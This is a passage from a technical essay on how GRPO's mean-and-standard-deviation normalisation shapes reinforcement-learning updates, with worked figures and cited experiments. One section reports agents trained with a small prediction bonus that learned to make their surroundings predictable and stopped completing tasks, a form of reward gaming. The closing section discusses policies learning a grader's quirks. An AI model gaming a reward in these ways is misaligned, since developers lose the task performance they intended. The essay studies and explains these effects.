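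Giving a large advantage to the one rollout whose verdict differs from the rest is a problem if the grader has made a mistake. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) considers groups of eight correct rollouts and a grader that independently gets 5% of verdicts wrong. About 34% of these groups would appear mixed and produce an update when they should produce none. If the grader wrongly fails one rollout, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.47 and the others get +0.35. (These are slightly smaller than the values above because the calculation uses the sample standard deviation.) Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be −0.875 and +0.125.

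### How often groups are silent

If the policy passes with probability $p$ and the rollouts are independent, the probability of a silent group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

The first term is the chance that all rollouts pass, and the second is the chance that all fail. *Where Groups Split* (2026) tracks the all-fail part separately. This is useful because the prompt may be too hard if every rollout fails, whereas the policy may have little left to learn from the prompt if every rollout passes.

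The last row of the table gives Bay and Yearick's calculation for Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each.

| Pass rate | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 20% or 80% | 41% | 17% | 3% | about 0 |
| 5% or 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
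| Big-Math problems | 59% | 44% | 32% | 17% |

At the common group size of eight, the formula predicts that 44% of Big-Math problems would produce no update. Drawing groups of eight from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so the formula fits real rollouts well. Llama failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and passed all 64 on 7.2%. Bay and Yearick's estimate that 11.2% would produce no update at any group size is probably too high. A problem with a true pass rate of 1% has a 53% chance of no passes in 64 attempts, and a larger group would sometimes include a pass.

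Measurements from training give similar rates. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained six Qwen2.5 models on 500 MATH problems of intermediate difficulty. With groups of eight, between 28% and 45% of groups were silent. Across 245 training configurations, the share of silent groups in the first 100 steps correlated at −0.79 with final accuracy. The configurations differed in model size and problem difficulty, so this doesn't show that silent groups caused the low accuracy. A small model on hard problems will have many silent groups and also score badly for other reasons.

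When every answer in a group gets the same reward, a KL penalty, if training includes one, still pulls the policy slightly towards the reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this by training on 190 MATH problems that a model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the update.

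### How large a group needs to be

Small groups weaken the average update, and the effect is much greater for hard and easy prompts. As a group grows, $\sigma$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a small group it is lower on average, partly because silent groups count as zero. Bay and Yearick calculate the fraction of the large-group update that a group of size $G$ achieves on average:

$$\varphi = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{8Gp(1-p)}.$$

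A group therefore needs about $1/(8\varepsilon p(1-p))$ rollouts to come within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the limit. This approximation underestimates the number needed for small groups at extreme pass rates, so these figures come from the exact sum. At a pass rate of 50%, a group needs 11 rollouts to reach 95% of the limit and 51 to reach 99%. At a pass rate of 5%, those numbers rise to 69 and 273. A group of eight reaches 93% of the limit when the pass rate is 50%, but only 54% of the limit when it is 5%.

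Spending 69 rollouts on one hard prompt may not be the best use of them. The same rollouts could cover eight hard prompts in groups of eight, and each prompt would get just over half the update it would get from the large group. In experiments by He and colleagues, groups of six to eight gave the best balance between having few silent groups and using little compute.

### From the pass rate to its arcsine

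Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what training maximises. To see why, we need the average of $\bar u_+ - \bar u_-$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{pass}]$, the average direction for passing rollouts is $\nabla p/p$. The average over all rollouts is zero, so the average for failing ones must be $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. The difference is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}.$$

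In a large group, GRPO multiplies this by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right).$$

GRPO therefore raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the prompts, whereas an update without the division would raise the average of $p$. Statisticians have long used this arcsine transform because it makes the error in a measured rate about the same size whatever the true rate is. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) points out the transform's connection with GRPO.

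The transform gives improvements more weight when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. Going from 1% to 2% or from 98% to 99% raises $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ by 0.083, while going from 50% to 51% raises it by 0.020. The weight on a small improvement is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%.

GRPO gives hard prompts extra weight but still moves the policy most at a pass rate of 50%, as the identity shows. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* likewise describes GRPO as focusing on prompts of intermediate difficulty. The pass rate of a hard prompt usually responds only weakly to a change in the model's parameters, so $\nabla p$ is small, and the extra weight makes up for only part of this. In the simplest case, where one adjustable number controls the pass rate, a prompt at 5% gets an update 19% as large as one at 50% without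 dividing by the standard deviation, and 44% as large with it.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO's objective always increases with the pass rate, so a policy that passes every prompt every time would maximize both objectives. The choice between them affects the result when training stops early or when improving on one prompt makes the policy worse on another.

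### Dr. GRPO, DAPO and maximum likelihood

Several variants of GRPO treat the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its update is $\sigma^2(\bar u_+ - \bar u_-)$, and *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that the average update is exactly $\frac{G-1}{G}\nabla p$ at any group size. Dr. GRPO therefore maximises the ordinary pass rate, and the factor $\frac{G-1}{G}$ only changes the learning rate slightly.

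Tajwar and colleagues propose maximum-likelihood training, which divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. In a large group this gives the gradient of $\log p$, so the weight is $1/p$. This increases the weight of hard prompts much more than that of easy ones. The table shows the factor that multiplies $\bar u_+ - \bar u_-$ in a group of eight.

| Passes out of 8 | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | Maximum likelihood |
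|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

None of the three learns anything from a silent group, which limits how much weight hard prompts can gain in practice. The next table shows the weights on a small improvement in the pass rate, both in the large-group limit and in groups of eight. At every pass rate, Dr. GRPO's weight is 1 in the limit and 0.875 in groups of eight.

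| Pass rate | GRPO, limit | GRPO, groups of 8 | Maximum likelihood, limit | Maximum likelihood, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 | 2.6 | 100 | 6.8 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 2.5 | 20 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

As the pass rate approaches zero, each method's weight approaches the advantage of a lone pass in a group of $G$, which is $\sqrt{G-1}$ for GRPO and $G-1$ for maximum likelihood. With groups of eight, GRPO gives an improvement at a 5% pass rate only 1.3 times the weight of one at 50%, compared with 2.3 times with very large groups. Bay and Yearick also find that small groups reduce the extra weight GRPO gives to extreme pass rates on Big-Math. With very large groups, prompts with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the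 shares were 17.0% and 14.3%.

That simulation used 6,000 artificial prompts, each with a single trainable number in place of a language model. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started hardest had an average pass rate of 99% under GRPO and 88% under Dr. GRPO. But at the same learning rate, GRPO's updates are at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's at every pass rate, so part of its lead may come from faster training.

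DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) discards groups whose rollouts all pass or all fail and generates others until the batch contains only mixed groups. The groups it keeps get the same update as in GRPO, so DAPO doesn't extract more information from a given set of rollouts. It was the fastest method per step in Bay and Yearick's simulation but needed 3.5 times as many rollouts.

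He et al. compared these approaches on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO reached 65.0% on MATH. DAPO, which resamples to replace groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward, reached 68.3% with 1.8 times as many rollouts. Dropping those groups without replacing them reached 67.1%. Training used no KL penalty, so those groups already contributed nothing to the update, and dropping them could only change how training averaged the others. The 2-point gain over GRPO is therefore probably due to larger update steps or to chance, since each result had an error of about 1.5 points.

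Avoiding silent groups in the first place would take less compute. *Act Only When It Pays* found that prompts that were uninformative in one pass through the data usually stayed uninformative for a while, so a developer can skip them. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) samples more varied responses within each group, which produced fewer silent groups and made the training reward rise faster. *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses prompts that recently gave mixed groups. This greatly reduced the number of silent groups and sped up early learning, but final accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary method. In that case, silent groups had slowed training but hadn't limited what the model could learn.

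Giving hard prompts more weight improves results in some settings but not all. Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 maths problems with groups of 16. Maximum likelihood matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. When the models had many attempts at each problem, it beat both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of eight comparisons. On a small fixed dataset, GRPO improved faster at first but peaked after about 10 passes through the data, and maximum likelihood overtook it after about 30.

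In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 25,000 programming problems. Extra weight on hard problems helped the 7-billion-parameter model, but the 32-billion-parameter model did better when training focused on problems of medium difficulty. Their explanation is that a model may learn more from each success on a hard problem, but these successes are rare, so the updates are noisier and fewer groups are useful. The right weighting also changes during training, because hard problems become easier as the model improves.

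### Whether silent groups waste usable signal

*No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon et al., 2025) argues that silent groups contain useful feedback. Its method, RL-ZVP, gives the tokens in these groups non-zero advantages that depend on how uncertain the policy was at each token. The paper reports gains of up to 8.61 points over GRPO.

Other researchers have found much smaller gains, and in one case a loss. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), adding RL-ZVP to a GRPO pipeline raised scores by 0.1 to 0.3 points. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on silent groups, and RL-ZVP lowered its average from 62.3 to 61.3. Uncertainty at a token doesn't indicate whether the token helped or hurt, so the method can reinforce confused choices. Both papers propose rival methods, but they are better evidence than the original comparison of how well RL-ZVP works in other settings.

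He and colleagues instead add invented rewards when they calculate the mean and standard deviation of a group whose rollouts all passed or all failed. Lower invented rewards give every rollout in an all-pass group a positive advantage, and small positive ones give every rollout in an all-fail group a negative advantage. This restores the only information that GRPO's normalisation had removed, which is whether the group passed or failed, but it can't show which rollout was better. The method beat GRPO by about 4 to 6 points on average across seven benchmarks. But something seems to have gone wrong with the training, because GRPO lowered all six models' scores on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, fell from 86.3% to 65.3% with GRPO and reached only 69.7% with the invented rewards.

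Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Save Your Saturated Data*. They trained Qwen3 models on about 4,300 MATH problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts before this training, and measured average scores on eight benchmarks of maths, reasoning and instruction-following.

| Training on all-pass problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
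| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| GRPO with two invented zero rewards | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| GRPO with three invented zero rewards | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Correct rollouts with the final answer made wrong | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Wrong solutions written by the policy | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Ordinary GRPO still improved the models somewhat, probably because some of these problems later gave a training signal. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 66% chance of passing eight times in a row, but about a third of its later groups on that problem would include a fail.

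The invented zeros helped the smaller model and harmed the larger one. Adding more zeros raises the advantage of every real rollout, from 0.33 with one zero to 0.97 with eight. But Qwen3-4B scored 36.6 with one zero and 32.4 with eight, and it did worse with every version than with ordinary GRPO. Larger advantages need not improve results, because all eight rollouts get the same advantage and the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it wrote. On average this favours correct responses, but when nearly every response is already correct, there is little to gain and most of the update reflects accidental features of the sample.

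These results seem to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that invented rewards help. This may be partly because their data also included all-fail groups. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, invented rewards raised accuracy by 4.6 points when applied only to all-fail groups and by 2.2 points when applied only to all-pass groups.

The most successful method in Yang and colleagues' experiments was to ask the policy to write two deliberately wrong solutions and group them with six correct ones. The group-standard-deviation identity helps explain why this worked better than changing the final answer of a correct rollout. Two fails in a group of eight give a $\sigma$ of 0.43 however the fails are produced, so the difference must lie in $\bar u_+ - \bar u_-$. If a failed rollout differs from the passes only in its last line, the update also penalises the good reasoning they share, so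 a solution that is wrong throughout provides a more useful contrast.

The grader supplies almost none of this new signal, because a deliberately wrong solution is nearly certain to fail and its verdict therefore carries close to zero bits. The information about what a plausible mistake looks like must already have been in the policy, and the artificial fail let GRPO use it. The all-pass groups therefore contained little unused information about the grader's standard. The method also helped when only 40% of the training problems were all-pass, raising the average from 38.0 to 39.8. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, it beat ordinary GRPO by only 0.7 points.

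## What GRPO does to graded, multi-part and per-step rewards

GRPO removes both the level of a group's continuous scores (how good the responses were overall) and their spread (how far apart the scores were). Losing the level does little harm, but losing the spread makes a tiny difference between responses count as much as a large one, even if the tiny difference is only noise or comes from a reward that the developer meant to be minor.

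### Level and spread

If a grader multiplies every score in a group by 10 and adds 50, the advantages stay the same, so scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 produce the same update as scores of 51, 52 and 54. Normalisation reduces a group of $G$ independent scores to $G-2$ independent numbers, because subtracting the mean makes the advantages sum to zero and dividing by the standard deviation makes their squares sum to $G$. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) states both constraints, along with a limit of $\sqrt{G-1}$ on the size of any advantage.

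GRPO's advantages preserve only the order of the scores in a group and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. With three rollouts, the advantages show the order and where the middle score lies between the other two. With only two, the better response gets +1 and the worse one −1 whether their scores differ by 0.001 or 0.9, so a continuous score becomes a comparison and carries at most as much information as a preference label.

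We can use the Gaussian model of a noisy score to calculate how many bits GRPO's normalization removes. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 15, each score carries 2 bits about a response's quality, so two scores carry 4 bits. Two of those bits are about the pair's average, and subtracting the mean removes them. The other 2 bits are about the difference between the scores. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of that difference, which carries 0.74 bits, the same as a verdict made from one such score. Larger groups lose a much smaller share of their information. Eight scores carry 16 bits, of which subtracting the mean removes 2 and the division removes about 1.5.

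Subtracting the group's mean reward doesn't change the average direction of the update. It removes information about how hard the prompt was, but not about which response was better. GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which removes information about how much the choice between responses matters. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, strategy A beats strategy C by 0.1 on two questions and loses by 0.8 on the third. If each question gets one rollout of each strategy, C's advantages under GRPO are −1, −1 and +1, so training moves towards A. With only the mean subtracted, they are −0.05, −0.05 and +0.4, so training moves towards C, which is better overall.

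### When scores are close together

*TreeRPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of the problem. Rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1 and rewards of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 both have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.01. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so both groups get advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. The division doubles the differences in the first group and multiplies those in the second by 100.

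TreeRPO samples a tree of continuations to estimate the chance of success after each reasoning step, and uses these estimates as rewards. With eight branches at each of three levels, an early step has at most 64 completions, so an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of at least 0.06, and a gap of 0.02 would usually be noise. Yang and colleagues discard groups whose rewards differ by 0.1 or less, and they divide by $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward, instead of by the standard deviation. With this divisor, the example's advantages become ±2 and ±0.04. The full method scored 2.9 points higher than GRPO on average across four maths benchmarks, but it also changed how the policy sampled its rollouts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new divisor.

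Verdicts can't produce a group with such a small spread. In a group of eight with at least one pass and one fail, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5. Dividing by it can therefore change one group's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most 1.51. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) also derives this figure. Continuous scores have no such limit. That study trained models to recommend lists of items and rewarded each item by the share of up to 40 people who had named it. If one list in a group of eight contains an item that one person in 40 named, that list scores 0.025 and the others score 0. Its advantage is +2.65, the same as if all 40 people had named the item.

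One training run with this reward became unstable, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* treats this run as a worst case. Once the researchers controlled the length of the lists, another model trained normally, and dividing by each group's standard deviation helped.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain the risk by writing each reward as true quality plus noise. The division gives every prompt's advantages the same total variance, however much of it is noise. Here is an example with two prompts:

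| | Responses differ clearly | Responses are nearly equal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true quality | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation of noise | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share of reward variance that is noise | 6% | 86% |
| Variance of advantages, mean subtracted only | 0.0425 | 0.0029 |
| Variance of advantages under GRPO | 1 | 1 |

Without the division, the first prompt's advantages have about 15 times the variance of the second's, and noise accounts for 11% of the total variance across both prompts. The division raises that share to 46%. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that the mean squared error of a prompt's update is at least proportional to the noise variance divided by the product of the reward variance and the number of rollouts. More rollouts therefore reduce the error, but a prompt with little reward variance needs many more of them.

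Dividing by the standard deviation does limit the effect of a score that is far too high. Suppose a bug gives rollout D in the running example a score of 10 instead of 0. The advantages of A, B, C and D become −0.53, −0.58, −0.63 and +1.73. Training now pushes the policy towards the worst response, and the differences between the other three almost disappear. But with four rollouts no advantage can exceed $\sqrt 3$, or about 1.73, whereas D's advantage would be 6.9 if training subtracted only the mean.

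### Training without the division

Without the division by the group's standard deviation, GRPO's advantages are the same as Dr. GRPO's. Dr. GRPO's effect on pass-or-fail verdicts follows from Bay and Yearick's identity. Li and colleagues tested removing the division by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts with continuous scores from a reward model, and Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems with pass-or-fail verdicts. They used groups of eight responses for both models.

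| Reward and test | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score: AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Reward-model score: Arena-Hard creative writing win rate | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Reward-model score: distinct answers per prompt | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| Maths verdict: accuracy in one attempt | 23.4% | 23.5% |
| Maths verdict: problems solved within 128 attempts | 53.4% | 53.4% |

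Removing the division helped with the noisy scores and made no difference with the verdicts. Li and colleagues conclude that the division is harmful when rewards are noisy and close together, and harmless when they are reliable. But the spread of eight verdicts can also vary only slightly between mixed groups, while the spread of eight scores can vary greatly, and the experiment doesn't show which difference matters more. The gain on Arena-Hard is also less certain than it looks, because the error intervals of the two results overlap.

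Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, found a similar benefit with a different kind of score. Their reward combined a checklist written for each prompt, a language model's overall rating, and programs that checked explicit requirements such as length. They compared the usual normalisation with a version that subtracted the mean but, instead of dividing by the standard deviation, multiplied by 6 to keep the advantages at roughly their usual size. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, both versions improved at about the same rate at first, but the version without the division then improved faster and reached a higher peak, both on the training reward and on IFEval, a test of following instructions. They report this as a diagnostic experiment and show curves but no final scores, so it supports the direction of the effect but gives little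 idea of its size.

The division is therefore mostly harmless for verdicts in small groups, and for scores that are reliable and have a similar spread on every prompt. It can help when a grader uses a wider scale on some prompts than on others for no good reason. It is most likely to do harm once a policy has improved enough that its responses to a prompt are almost equally good, because noise then causes more of the differences between their scores.

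### Several rewards added together

Developers often want a response to meet several requirements, such as giving the right answer in the right format. The usual method adds the rewards together and then normalises the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this loses information in a group of two rollouts with two pass-or-fail rewards. Each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2, so the group has six possible combinations of totals, ignoring order.

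| Totals of the two rollouts | GRPO | Mean subtracted only | Each reward normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0, 1 and 1, or 2 and 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |

GRPO gives the six combinations only two distinct sets of advantages. When one response meets neither requirement, the other gets the same advantage whether it meets one requirement or both. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, which keeps three sets. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch, which doesn't change the number of sets. Liu and colleagues report advantages of 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2 because they use the sample standard deviation.

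GDPO's gain over GRPO is modest in bits. If each rollout has a 50% chance of meeting each requirement, and all outcomes are independent, the four rewards carry 4 bits. GRPO's advantages keep 1.58 of those bits, and GDPO's keep 2.03. Subtracting only the mean also keeps 2.03 bits, because it separates the same cases as GDPO.

In larger groups, separate normalisation also gives more weight to the requirement that fewer rollouts meet. Suppose only the first of four rollouts is correct, and only the second and third are short enough. The total rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives each of the first three an advantage of +0.58. GDPO gives the correct rollout +0.73 and the two short ones +0.42 each.

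When three rollouts each have a total reward of 1, normalising two equally weighted rewards separately still gives zero advantages, although Liu and colleagues argue that separate normalisation can give such a group nonzero ones. If the first reward is 1, 1, 0 across the rollouts, the second must be 0, 0, 1, so their normalised values are opposites and cancel when added.

The GDPO experiments tested the method on tool calling with Qwen2.5-Instruct models, using groups of four responses. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results on BFCL-v3, averaged over five runs.

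| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO beat GRPO by 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation slightly increased the number of distinct advantages but did not improve convergence, and the policy never learned the format. This is likely because correctness has six times the range of format, so groups with large differences in correctness dominate training without the division. The division gives a full-sized update even to a group whose rollouts differ only in format. If this explanation is right, the amplification that makes noise harmful would have helped here, because the developers cared about the small difference.

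GDPO's lead over GRPO may also come partly from this change in weight. Separate normalisation gives format and correctness the same spread within each group, so format counts for much more than in the original sum. The tool-calling experiment didn't compare GDPO with a simple sum that gave format a larger weight.

For maths, the two rewards were for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME problems after 500 training steps with groups of 16 responses.

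| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods made the models much more concise but somewhat less accurate on these hard problems, and accuracy fell less with GDPO. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, tied in one and less accurate in four, so its accuracy advantage is less consistent than Liu and colleagues suggest.

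Changing the reward raised AIME accuracy at least as much as switching from GRPO to GDPO. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. More of its responses also exceeded the length limit (29.2% with GRPO and 12.3% with GDPO), so some of the gain probably came from longer reasoning.

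Continuous rewards lose information in the same way when a developer adds them together. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) rewarded image captions for accuracy, coverage and language. GRPO treats scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 the same as three scores of 0.6, because both sets total 1.8. Normalising each reward separately raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on DCScore, a test of caption accuracy and completeness, from 43.3 before training to 52.0. Normalising the total lowered it to 38.0.

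Hidden trade-offs may not have caused this failure. Normalising the total reward shortened the average caption from 131 to 96 words or tokens, while normalising its parts separately lengthened it to 203. Removing the length penalty also produced short captions and a low score (39.0), even with separate normalisation. The summed reward may have given too little weight to the part that discouraged short captions. And if a developer does want to maximise the total, two captions with the same total should get the same advantage.

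### How a small bonus can take over

A bonus that is tiny compared with the reward for success can still dominate training, as Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows with agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An agent got 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. It also had to predict some features of its next observation at each step, such as its location, and a program scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The bonus for step $t$ was

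$$0.1\,(\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}),$$

where $\Phi_t$ is the score for that step's prediction. If the scores in an episode are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, the bonuses are +0.06 and −0.03. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so the bonuses for a whole episode can never add up to more than 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

That limit offers no protection in a group where every rollout fails. The reward for success is the same for all of them, so the bonus accounts for most of the remaining differences. Let $s_i$ be rollout $i$'s total change in prediction score and $\lambda$ the size of the bonus, here 0.1. If nothing else varies, the advantage is

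$$\hat A_i=\frac{\lambda(s_i-\bar s)}{\lambda\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}.$$

The factor $\lambda$ cancels, so making the bonus smaller doesn't change the update. This group would have been silent without the bonus, but now it produces a full-sized update that concerns only the predictions.

Wang's training code made the effect stronger by normalising individual steps instead of whole rollouts. Four rollouts of up to 50 steps give up to 200 values, the most extreme of which can have an advantage of about 14. In groups where every rollout failed, the measured advantages reached 5 to 9 in either direction, compared with about 0.1 when training subtracted only the mean. When $\lambda$ was reduced from 0.1 to 0.01, the advantages stayed about as large and the agents still failed.

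The agents learned to make their surroundings predictable. Their prediction accuracy rose to nearly 100%, they used all 50 steps, and they stopped completing tasks. Wang compares this to the "dark room" problem, the puzzle of why a creature that tries to avoid surprises wouldn't stay in a dark, empty room. As the agents completed fewer tasks, more groups contained only failures, which gave the bonus even more influence. All eleven runs that kept this bonus and the usual normalisation collapsed, across three model sizes. Once an agent had collapsed, neither removing the bonus nor changing the normalisation helped it recover.

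This differs from the collapse in Gernitis's experiment, where long sums of step scores rewarded extra steps. In Wang's experiment the sum had a strict limit, and Wang identified the division as the cause by changing nothing else. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average success rate over the last six checks.

| Bonus | Normalisation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | GRPO | 49.5% |
| Prediction | GRPO | 1.0% |
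| Prediction | Mean subtracted only | 51.6% |
| None | Mean subtracted only | 52.6% |
| Prediction | GRPO, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% |
| Prediction | Bonus normalised separately and limited | 31.2% |
| Random, with the same variance | GRPO | 23.4% |

These averages have a standard error of about 3 points, and most come from one run. Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the bonus still didn't help. GDPO-style separate normalisation also prevented the collapse, but the agent scored well below the version with no bonus, because the normalisation still amplified small differences in the predictions before limiting them.

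On a larger test of 140 tasks, removing the division from GRPO helped even without the bonus, raising the success rate from 42.9% to 57.9% with the same random seed. Part of the difference may come from the 0.1 penalty for invalid actions, which GRPO would also have amplified in groups where every attempt failed.

A minor reward can also dominate outside all-fail groups. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the main reward is continuous, the prediction bonus also damaged training. If the main rewards in a group are close together, a bonus can account for most of the spread even when some responses did better than others.

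### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Some rewards depend on how a response compares with the others in its group, for instance to encourage variety. Each response then affects the others' rewards and therefore the baseline, so subtracting the group's mean changes the objective. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO gives a response credit for lowering the others' rewards, so it rewards outscoring the others instead of contributing to a shared result.

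With two rollouts, a bonus for being different has no effect, because both responses get the same bonus and it cancels when training subtracts the mean. In a group of $G$, a bonus based on differences between pairs keeps only $\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$ of its proper weight, which is a third for four rollouts, three-sevenths for eight, and always less than half. The subtraction causes this, so removing the division doesn't fix it.

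Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to match the distribution of survey answers from people in a given country. With two rollouts per question, GRPO converged on the majority answer, and the squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method, Team-GRPO, lowered the error to 0.08 by crediting each response with its effect on the group's reward. GRPO's error was still 0.18 with four or eight rollouts per question.

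### Whether more distinct advantages carry more information

An update with more distinct advantages doesn't necessarily carry more useful information. The clearest test is Wang's random bonus, which gave different advantages to rollouts that would otherwise have had the same one, but carried no information about the task. The success rate fell by 26 points, so it would have been better to leave those groups out of the update.

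Real distinctions between rewards can also fail to improve training. In the recommendation study, a reward based on the share of people who named an item had up to 41 levels, but training on it gave about the same results as a reward of 1 for any item that someone had named. The tool-calling results are harder to interpret. GDPO produced more distinct advantages and better results, but it also changed the weight of each reward. Removing the division from GRPO slightly increased the number of distinct advantages, yet the model completely failed to learn the format, so the weights seem to matter more than the number of distinct advantages. A fairer test would compare GDPO with a weighted sum in which each reward has the same average influence.

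Grading the same responses repeatedly gives a better indication of how much usable information an advantage carries, though it misses errors that a grader makes every time. Weng and colleagues took 16 responses to each of 100 prompts and graded them ten times. With only the checklist and overall rating, a response's advantage changed sign between gradings 18.6% of the time, so training would have made the same response more likely under one grading and less likely under another. Adding the programs that checked explicit requirements reduced this to 11.8%. Dividing by the standard deviation can make an unreliable advantage much larger, though it can't change its sign.

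## How much of a grader's own preferences each kind of reward can pass on

A policy can learn a grader's consistent errors and tastes just as it learns the task. Coarser rewards can filter out some of these, but even a pass-or-fail verdict can convey a lot of them when the grader's doubts are concentrated on one kind of question.

### Task bits and grader bits

We can split a grader's standard into two parts. Let $T$ be which responses are right, and let $G$ be everything else that affects the reward, such as a fondness for lists or a mistaken belief about history. For a reward $R$ on a rollout $y$,

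$$I(R;T,G\mid y)=I(R;T\mid y)+I(R;G\mid T,y).$$

The first term counts bits about the task, and the second counts bits about the grader. If a program checks answers without error, $T$ alone determines the reward and the second term is zero. With a language model as judge, both terms are usually above zero. Suppose an answer is known to be right, and the judge will score it 0.92 if it prefers lists and 0.90 if it doesn't, with both equally likely. The score then carries one bit about the judge's preference. If the developer turns scores into verdicts by passing everything above 0.5, the answer passes either way, so the verdict carries no information about that preference.

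Whether a grading rule is part of the task or a quirk of the grader depends on what the developer wants. For example, a rule that answers must be in a box is part of the task only if the developer chose it.

### Four correct answers

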